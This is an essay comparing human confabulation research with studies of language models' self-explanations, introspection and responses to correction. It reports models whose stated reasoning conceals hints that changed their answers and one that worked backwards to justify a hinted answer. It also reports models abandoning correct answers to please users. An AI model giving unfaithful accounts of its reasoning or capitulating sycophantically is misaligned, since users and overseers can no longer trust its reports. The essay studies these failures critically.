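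Ben Newell and David Shanks raised a different objection in 2014. If shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and kept the latest pair whenever they noticed no difference, this rule of thumb was the immediate cause of their choice, and they could truthfully deny that position mattered to them. An effect on a group also doesn't reveal what caused one person's choice. By chance, about 13 of the 52 shoppers would have taken the rightmost pair, and about 21 did, so position may have made the difference for only about eight.

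Some later evidence for hidden causes is weaker still. Bortolotti cites a study by Simone Schnall and colleagues in which a bad smell or a dirty desk made people's moral judgements harsher without their noticing. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined many experiments of this kind and found a small average effect, which disappeared when they allowed for unpublished negative results. If the smell had no influence, people who didn't mention it were not confabulating.

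### The wrong photograph

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues made the mismatch much more obvious in 2005. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

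Participants noticed the swap immediately in 13 per cent of the 354 trials analysed. The total was no more than 26 per cent even with the people who later said they had suspected something. The others explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details that only the wrong photograph contained. One participant said he liked earrings, but the woman he had chosen wore none. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

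The reasons people gave for swapped and real choices differed little in detail, emotion or certainty. This may mean that people also construct their explanations for real choices afterwards, though the measures may have been too coarse to detect a difference. Memory also matters more in choice blindness than in the stockings study, because a person has to remember the first face well enough to compare it with the second to notice the swap.

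Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the procedure in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had chosen. Participants noticed the swap in 80 per cent of those cases. The interview may have strengthened their memory of the face more than their knowledge of why they preferred it. Either way, people can often give a better account of a choice than they do when simply asked for reasons.

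### How a model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic study that traced a circuit for declining questions, also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two routes in parallel. One estimated that the answer was near 92. The other used only the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

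When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. This explanation is partly right, because the network did combine the last digits, but the computation the researchers traced has no step that carries the 1.

Their explanation is that a model learns to describe addition from people's written descriptions, but learns to add by a separate process that those descriptions do not guide. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of the shoppers, in which a commonly held theory also supplies the reason. Unlike the shoppers, however, the model is not a person, and the theory in its reply is about how people add.

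The evidence is limited, partly because the researchers traced the calculation in a simplified stand-in for the network, although they then checked such results by changing the original. They say the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The sum is also a single example, so it shows that a model's explanation can differ from its method but not how often this happens.

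### Hints that change the answer

A simpler test needs only the model's written output. Researchers ask a reasoning model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests of this kind in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where a hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

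Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, some released in early 2026. He gave each model 498 questions, without hints and with six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and, by his main measure, acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

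The table gives the results for the five hints that added text to the question. Young's main measure used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. His second method searched for telltale phrases, then sent only the unclear cases to three other models.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, main measure | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
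| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data tags list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The phrase search and the judge differ by more than 43 points on the professor hint. A model can mention the professor and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. The phrase search counts that as an acknowledgement, but a judge checking whether the answer depended on the hint may not. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what an honest explanation of an answer's cause has to include.

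The measurements are also sensitive to wording. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of the hints in Young's test, nearly twice the earlier rate. Young suggests that the increase may be due to his more explicit hints, a different version of the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The model may also have switched some answers for reasons unrelated to the hint, since any change to a prompt can alter an answer. In those cases there was no influence to acknowledge, so the true rate of acknowledgement could be higher than measured.

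Young also searched the models' reasoning and final answers separately. On average, the models mentioned the hints in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned them in 93 per cent of its reasoning traces and in none of its final answers. Young concludes that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hints. This goes further than the evidence, because a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. The omission still matters to users who see only the final answer.

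Such mismatches also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for them in ordinary questions. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another and also "yes" to the reverse question, giving a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments must be wrong, and a bias towards "yes" may have decided both answers. Reasoning models did better than others but still made such errors.

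### Reasons that help to produce the answer

A shopper explains her choice after making it, so the explanation cannot have caused the choice. A reasoning model, however, writes its reasoning first, and that reasoning becomes part of the context for the final answer, so it can influence the answer. The small DeepSeek model was right more often with reasoning than without it, so the reasoning helped it reach some of its correct answers.

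Researchers can measure this contribution by altering the text. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. Young reports that the effect varied considerably between tasks. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models sometimes reached the right answer despite such changes. If the answer stays the same regardless of what the reasoning contains, the reasoning is more like the shopper's explanation.

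Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes both accurate explanations and apparently invented ones. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched a step inside the network, computing the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that led there. The missing trace is only moderate evidence that Claude invented the calculation, because Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures a fraction of the network's computation. The backwards reasoning is stronger evidence, since the researchers could see the hint shaping the steps that were supposed to justify the hinted answer.

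Reasoning that omits a hint can therefore be incomplete without being invented. Suppose a model compares four answers, finds two of them equally good and chooses the one that the professor preferred. The comparison helped to eliminate the other two, but an explanation that mentions only the comparison omits the reason for the final choice. Softness could not have played even this partial role in the stockings study, because the pairs were identical.

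### Reporting a concept that researchers planted

Models may still have some access to their own states despite these failures. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for this by inserting a known concept into a model. He recorded the model's activations for a word such as "dust" and subtracted the average for other words. In a new prompt, he told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one, adding the difference to its activations while it answered.

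At the most effective layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never reported one. In one failed trial with the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean remained calm.

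Lindsey requires that a model's report of its internal state be accurate, that the report depend on that state, and that the model represent the state as its own instead of merely having an impulse to say a word. He acknowledges that his experiments do not directly demonstrate the last condition.

Another of his experiments closely resembles the swapped photographs. He forced an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually answered that the word was an accident. But when he also added the concept of bread to Claude's internal activations before the forced word, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Adding the concept after the forced word did not have this effect.

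Claude usually disowned the forced word, whereas most people accepted the wrong photograph. This comparison makes the model look better than it should, because "bread" in an unrelated conversation is much easier to notice than a swapped face. The altered trials are more informative because they show that the model's answer depended partly on a trace of what it had been about to say. When that trace was false, the model's account of its intention was false too.

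### Detecting that something is unusual

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on two very large open models with 821 concepts. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9 per cent of its coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in no more than 13.9 per cent. Llama 3.1 405B reported an injection in up to 31.7 per cent and named the right concept in up to 12.9 per cent. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

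When Qwen named the wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. Wrong guesses were generally common, concrete and pleasant words with no apparent connection to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something has happened and then confabulate what it was. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

Some of the "yes" answers did not reflect detection. At one setting, an injection also led Qwen to claim in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a readiness to agree explains only part of the effect.

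In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that the remainder is introspection. They added trials in which the wording of the prompt pushed a model towards a concept but nobody altered the network. Four open models often reported injections in these trials too, even when explicitly told to distinguish the prompt's influence from an injection. The models may therefore respond to anything unusual, whether in the text or inside the network. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

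They also re-examined an earlier experiment in which Llama models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' internal numbers. A simple classifier that had only the input words predicted the labels about as well. Nisbett and Wilson applied the same reasoning to their outsiders, arguing that an account is not evidence of access to internal processes if someone without that access can give an equally good one.

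In some cases a model has more information than its reply reveals. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that the probabilities inside a model reflected injections that the model denied in its reply. Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in the middle layers of both their models, where the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection. Later layers suppressed this difference.

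### A closer parallel than memory

Comparing a model with the shoppers avoids the main difficulty of comparing it with an amnesic patient, which is that a model has no personal past to misremember. A model does produce answers that have causes, and the researcher knows at least one of those causes independently, such as a card trick or a line about a professor. The researcher can then check whether the person or model identifies that cause or gives a more believable one instead.

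Researchers also have better controls with models than with people. They can ask the same model the same question with and without the hint, but they can't have a shopper choose again with no memory of the first choice. They can then alter the network and check whether the model's explanation changes.

An explanation belongs in this category only if it is about what caused the model's own behaviour. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) found that when models adjusted a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, their changes succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations did. He discusses this in terms of confabulation, but the explanations were about why the changes worked, so an error in one shows a poor understanding of compilers. An engineer can make the same kind of error and still describe her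 own thinking correctly.

Failing to mention a hint is also weaker evidence of confabulation than giving a false reason. The man who praised the earrings gave a reason that could not have been his real one. A model that never mentions the professor has left out a cause. It has also invented one if its stated reasons had no effect on the answer. The sum is a clearer case, because the model's reply describes a step that the researchers did not find in its calculation.

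Training may improve models' self-reports. Plunkett and colleagues, whose 2025 study Lindsey discusses, trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The model could then report those weights accurately without seeing its own choices. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which a little training raised the detection of injected concepts to as much as 95.5 per cent, with the right concept named in 71.2 per cent of trials. Singh and colleagues warn that such training may teach a model one task instead of revealing a general ability. Petitmengin's interviews leave a similar doubt about people, who may notice that a photograph has been swapped without knowing why they preferred one face to the other.

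## Belief, motive and response to correction

Clinical confabulations can matter much more than the reason a shopper invents in a survey for choosing a pair of stockings. *Confabulation: Constructing motivated memories* (Fotopoulou, 2005) describes a patient called David, who was worried because he had not heard from his mother for a while. He slipped away from his sister and went to his mother's house. The strangers who opened the door told him, as they had several times before, that they had bought the house 15 years earlier, when his parents died. David left without believing them.

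### What it would take for a model to believe its answer

Bortolotti describes confabulators as believing their own stories. Some also act on them. A hospital patient called MB told his examiner he had to go and buy some clothes. Dalla Barba and La Corte report that he then tried to leave his room, saying a taxi was waiting downstairs.

Some confabulated beliefs fade sooner than David's. Ron, another of Fotopoulou's patients, once expected an evening visit from a woman he called his girlfriend, though they had never been a couple. When the time came, he showed no disappointment and seemed to have forgotten about her.

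On a functional view of the mind, a belief is any state that forms and changes in response to evidence, combines with other beliefs, and guides what the believer says and does. On this view, a language model could have beliefs without being conscious, and experiments can help determine whether it has them.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, looked for a state of this kind in three small open models. They asked each model to name a person who met two conditions, such as a politician born in New York City, and kept the wrong answers that the model had enough information to reject. For example, a model might answer "Hillary Clinton" but, in a separate conversation, correctly say where she was born. When allowed to continue writing after these answers, the models took back between 1.5 and 26 per cent of them, depending on the model and the type of question.

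They also trained a probe on other sets of questions to tell right answers from wrong ones, using the network's internal numbers just after each answer. On the new questions, the probe identified errors poorly but was much better at predicting which answers the model would take back. Yang and Jia call what the probe measures the model's momentary belief. When they shifted the internal numbers towards "wrong" at the last token of an answer, the models retracted more than 70 per cent of their answers. Shifting them towards "right" reduced retractions almost to zero.

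This state is partly like a belief, because it affects whether the model retracts what it has written. The models also seem sincere in a limited sense. Yang and Jia considered whether the models registered their errors but failed to mention them, but the probe usually scored the uncorrected answers as right. However, the state can conflict with the answer the same model gives a moment later in another conversation, whereas David kept his belief after several corrections from the people living in the house.

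Saadat and Nemzer (2026) argue in *Certainty robustness* that language models maintain no "conscious state of belief" and use no internal measure of confidence when a user asks "Are you sure?" Yang and Jia's experiment counts against the second claim, though it has no bearing on consciousness. In the models they tested, an internal signal influenced whether the model kept its answer.

The signal may still not deserve the name "belief". Yang and Jia acknowledge that probes of this kind often fail on unfamiliar data. The signal might only mark the sort of text that corrections tend to follow. This is less likely because they trained the probe without examples of retraction, but the case would be stronger if the same state guided several kinds of behaviour. For instance, a model that "believed" Clinton was born in New York should also use that when planning a tour of politicians' birthplaces.

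### Pleasant stories and dark ones

Fotopoulou mainly asked whether patients' wishes influence what they confabulate. One patient, Harry, said that the president of the United States had visited his office and talked about golf with him as an equal. Another, Anna, described a lovely recent trip to her childhood home with her sister, who had died more than 20 years before.

Mistaking the past for the present is a simpler explanation for such stories than wishful thinking. For someone in hospital after a stroke, almost any memory of working life or a holiday is more pleasant than the present, so a patient who makes this mistake will often seem to be describing what he wants.

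Fotopoulou looked for a positive bias in 13 patients with severe confabulation, comparing them with healthy people and with patients who had frontal damage or amnesia but did not confabulate. In the first group study, patients with damage on both sides of the brain showed a positive bias in their spontaneous confabulations. The second study used a recognition test and found that the bias went beyond what errors about time and reality could explain. In the third, people retold emotional stories, some about themselves and others about someone else. The confabulating patients changed the stories in self-serving ways, and neither amnesia nor poor executive function accounted for this. This result is the hardest to explain by old habits, because the stories were new.

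Other confabulations are frightening or sad. Tony, who remembered his stroke as an explosion in his head, said he had seen pieces of his brain fall to the ground and his daughter pick them up with tweezers. Nahum and colleagues' patients included the man who set out to arrange his wife and daughter's funeral and the man who thought soldiers had come to kill him. These cases show that not every confabulation fulfils a wish, but they are compatible with a wishful bias that appears only on average.

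Fotopoulou studied a patient with paranoid confabulations and concluded that patients form their stories according to the values and goals they had before the injury. This view allows for unpleasant stories as well as pleasant ones, but it also makes the theory harder to refute. In her account, damage to the orbital and medial prefrontal cortex releases emotional associations that are normally held back. The injury explains why patients confabulate, and emotion helps explain what they say. She did not claim that wishes alone cause confabulation.

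Schnider's theory of reality filtering gives wishes no such role. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* reports an experiment in which pleasant material had no effect on the filter. Wishes could still affect which memories come to mind before any filtering takes place.

A confabulation may also benefit a patient who did not produce it for that purpose. *The epistemic innocence of clinical memory distortions* argues that inaccurate memories can give people with severe memory loss a sense of competence and self-worth, and keep them from having nothing to say. This claim is about effects rather than motives. Bortolotti makes the same distinction for everyday confabulation, whose benefits she says people do not intend.

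Language models face a different kind of pressure because their replies are scored in post-training. Saadat and Nemzer describe how a rater might prefer a model that apologises and offers another answer over one that insists on its first. They cite a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in which both people and scoring programs sometimes preferred a wrong but agreeable answer to a correct one. Training on such preferences makes a model more likely to agree, even without a wish to please.

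The resulting biases also differ in direction. Harry's story flattered him, while a model that adopts a user's mistake flatters the user. Developers can change a model's rewards and check whether the bias shrinks, but nobody can change a patient's wishes to run the same experiment.

### Henry's children

Henry, the patient who thought he had been married for four months instead of 30 years, said when challenged that his four children were adopted. Bortolotti calls the false length of the marriage a primary confabulation and the adoption a secondary one, because Henry produced it to defend the first claim.

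Henry's reply would make sense if he really had married four months ago, since adoption would be a good explanation for four children. His mistake was to keep the false claim and change his account of the rest of his life to fit it, when he could have resolved the contradiction just as well by dropping that claim.

In *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017) suggest that secondary confabulation is one reason families rarely succeed in correcting patients. Relatives seldom have conclusive evidence to hand, and the patient can answer each objection with a new claim. Patients may also trust relatives less than they trust a therapist. Unsystematic confrontation sometimes increases confabulation.

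We might expect a language model to behave like Henry, because its earlier answer is part of the context for its next one. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found a tendency of this kind in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked for a final choice, sometimes with advice from a fictitious second model. When its first answer was in the context, Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced that answer with "xx", it did so 32.5 per cent of the time. The effect disappeared when they attributed the first answer to a different model.

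The same models also reacted too strongly to disagreement. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.8, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time chooses the other option. By Bayes' rule, the probability should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63,

so the model should become less confident but keep its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that opposing advice lowered confidence by more than this rule allows. Supporting advice had a much weaker effect. A model can therefore be stubborn when nobody objects and give way too easily when somebody does.

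### Telling a model that it is wrong

Saadat and Nemzer measured both failures on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. They replied to every answer, right or wrong, with "Are you sure?" in some runs and "You are wrong!" in others. Neither reply contained any information about the problem.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers lost / errors corrected after "Are you sure?" | Right answers lost / errors corrected after "You are wrong!" |
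|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 / 10 | 93 / 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 / 7 | 14 / 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 / 6 | 30 / 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 / 12 | 14 / 18 |

Claude gave up 71 per cent of its correct answers when the user flatly contradicted it, but corrected only 11 of its 69 errors. GPT-5.2 gave up more correct answers after the mild question than after the contradiction. Gemini kept most of its correct answers in both cases and corrected about a third of its errors after "You are wrong!" The table does not show how often a model defended an error as Henry did, because an answer that stayed wrong may have been the old error or a new one.

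In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged 14 models on facts, explanations and advice in fields such as health and law, and sorted 32,340 responses. The models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of responses, softened it in 18.4 per cent, abandoned it in 15.1 per cent and replaced it in 1.5 per cent. In 85 per cent, they apologised, praised the user or otherwise sided with the user. Of the responses that contained an explicit apology, 59 per cent still kept the claim, so users who take an apology as an admission of error will often be mistaken.

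GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in only 0.8 per cent of these responses, which is hard to reconcile with the 72 correct answers it gave up in the other test. The two tests used different kinds of questions, and how readily a model gives way may depend heavily on the task. Alnasser and colleagues did not score whether the original claims were true, so their 65 per cent includes both cases where a model was right to hold firm and cases where it defended an error.

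Language models can give up a correct answer under pressure from a user, even when they have good evidence for it. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models received documents containing everything needed to answer, while a user insisted on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 32.9 percentage points for Nvidia's Nemotron and by 12.6 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Nemotron adopted the user's answer on 43.3 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly without pressure. On the questions gpt-oss had answered correctly without pressure, it declined to answer more often than it accepted the user's wrong answer.

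Patients and models thus tend to make opposite errors when contradicted. David would not give up a false belief when the people living in the house told him the truth, whereas Nemotron often gave up a true answer even though the supporting documents were in its context. In both cases, the reply depends too little on the evidence.

### Building on earlier errors

An error can also spread when nobody challenges it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers inserted mistakes into a model's record of its own earlier turns in a long task. The more mistakes they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were affected too, including leading ones that answered without a separate reasoning stage.

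*Pigeonholing* (2026) found that models often repeat specific errors already in the context. When seven open models chose a wrong answer to a difficult science question, it matched an earlier mistake by the user or the model more than 75 per cent of the time. Part of this overlap is chance, because if a question has four options, a random wrong choice would match a single earlier mistake a third of the time, and would match one of several different mistakes more often. The models also became more confident after an answer had appeared in the context, even when it was wrong.

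In longer replies, false claims tend to follow other false claims. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that the smallest model was 1.08 times as likely to fabricate a claim after a fabrication as after a supported claim. For a model with eight billion parameters, the ratio was 1.71. This larger model fabricated 29 per cent of the claims that followed a supported one, which implies about 50 per cent of those that followed a fabrication.

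A difficult subject could produce a run of false claims without one error causing another. Chakrabarti reduced this problem by checking replies that contained both true and false claims. He also used a stronger model to adjust the word probabilities after a fabrication had begun, which cut the share of false claims in the rest of the reply by 35 to 74 per cent. This supports the view that one false claim leads to others. The paper's claim that bigger models are less reliable is misleading, because in one of his tests the share of supported claims rose from 37 per cent in the smallest model to 75 per cent in the largest of the same family.

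The runs also make detection harder. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, was about 30 per cent lower for later fabrications in a run than for the first. Once the context contains a false claim, the model's later answers tend to agree with it. Henry's second answer might be just as consistent if he were asked ten times, since adoption follows naturally from a four-month marriage.

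Recognising an error does not always undo its effect. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a faulty draft solution to a number puzzle and selected the cases in which the model explicitly judged the draft incorrect. In these cases, some of Nvidia's Nemotron models recovered and could even do better than with no draft, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than without one.

### Stories that return as memories

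Patients can later remember an imagined event as real. Fotopoulou's patient Dora woke up screaming after dreaming that rats had come into her house. The following week she said that rats had been in her room the day before and, because she clearly remembered her panic, insisted that it had really happened. The panic was real, which may have made the false memory more convincing.

*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) describes a similar problem in AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task step by step. The paper studies a design called Reflexion, in which the agent writes a note after each failed attempt about what went wrong, and the program adds the note to the context for the next attempt. The model's weights do not change, so it carries forward only the notes.

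Dixit and colleagues examined old records of an agent that used GPT-3.5 Turbo in a simulated household. The agent wrote at least one note in 50 of the 134 tasks. In 16 of those 50, at least half the later notes were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 notes from those 16 tasks named the task's object. In one case, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave. The agent had received the correct instructions at the start of every attempt.

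To find out whether the notes did harm, the researchers ran the 16 tasks again and erased the agent's memory before each attempt. The agent solved two of them on the first attempt, after previously needing seven and eight attempts. It still could not solve the other 14 in ten attempts, even without false notes, so memory cannot be the main reason for most of the failures.

Two of the figures also seem to conflict. Dixit and colleagues report that the original agent needed 7.6 attempts on average to solve these tasks, but elsewhere they count none of the 16 as solved within ten attempts. If the average is right, the agent sometimes succeeded while its notes were about the wrong object, which it could hardly have done if it kept looking for a tomato when the task was about a mug. The stored notes may not match the names of the tasks, which could also produce a count of exactly zero. Until someone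 has checked this, the two tasks that the agent solved faster without its notes are better evidence of harm than the 121 notes.

The researchers then had a program extract the task and the actions that had failed, and gave these to the agent before it wrote each note. The share of notes naming the right object rose to 86 per cent, and the agent solved three of the 16 tasks. The first improvement is unsurprising, because the agent had just been given the task. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, named the right object in all its notes under the original method but solved only two tasks. Both models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

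Agents that store their own conclusions still use this design, but a developer can label a note as the agent's own guess, compare it with the record of what happened, or delete it. Dora, by contrast, has no separate record of having dreamt about the rats, and nobody can remove the memory.

### Practice in checking

Triviño and colleagues tried to change how patients check their memories. They recruited 20 people who had confabulated for at least three months after a brain injury. All acted on their confabulations, for example by trying to leave for work. Ten received nine treatment sessions over three weeks, and the other ten waited three weeks without treatment.

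In each session a patient studied 12 items, such as pictures, news stories and photographs from their own life. The therapist asked the patient to recall the items at once and again ten minutes later, and to say where each memory had come from. She then went through every error and showed the original items again, to leave the patient in no doubt. She also told the patient to think before answering, and that giving no answer was better than guessing.

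The researchers measured the results in separate sessions, with different material and no feedback.

| Average number of responses | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

Treated patients replaced false answers mostly with correct ones. They also left slightly fewer questions unanswered than before, so they had not simply learned to keep quiet. Five people from the waiting group later had the treatment, and their average fell to 11.0 confabulations. According to relatives and therapists, only one of the ten patients in the treated group still acted on confabulations afterwards, and only occasionally.

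The difference between the groups is very large for such a short treatment, but the trial had weaknesses. Triviño and colleagues did not assign patients at random, and later assigned them by where they lived. The therapist knew who had received treatment. The waiting group did not get comparable attention from a therapist, so some of the benefit may have come from regular practice and encouragement. Only five patients were followed up later, and the three seen after three months averaged 14.7 confabulations. The trial also excluded people with dementia or a history of alcohol abuse, which ruled out most patients with Korsakoff's syndrome.

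Triviño and colleagues argue that the injury could not have destroyed the patients' ability to check memories, because they could not have rebuilt it in three weeks. They suggest that the patients still had the ability but did not use it. Normally, a sense of conflict between two competing memories prompts a person to look more closely. In these patients, the wrong memory may dominate so early that no conflict arises. Other test results fit this explanation. Among the 15 treated patients, false words in a free-recall test fell from 11.8 to 5.4, while correct recall after a delay barely changed. But the treatment trained attention, searching and checking together, so it is unclear which of them made the difference.

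Yang and Jia's models were in a similar position before training. They could produce the facts needed to reject their answers but rarely rejected them. After training on examples of retracting wrong answers and keeping right ones, the models retracted more accurately, and their internal signal matched the facts more closely. In both cases, practice on cases with known answers improved the use of information that was already available.

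Asking a model "Are you sure?" is closer to a relative's objection than to the therapist's feedback, because it comes without conclusive evidence. The therapist showed patients the picture or photograph they had misremembered. Dixit and colleagues' agent received similar evidence from the extracted record of failed actions, and it solved one more task with that record than with no memory.

The comparison is weaker when a model never learned the fact in question. The patients had studied every item shortly before the test, so a better search could turn a false answer into a correct one, whereas such a model can at best decline to answer. Researchers could separate better recall from more frequent refusal by counting a model's correct, false and missing answers before and after training, as Triviño and colleagues did with patients. If practice in checking works for models as it did for these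 patients, correct answers should increase, not only refusals.
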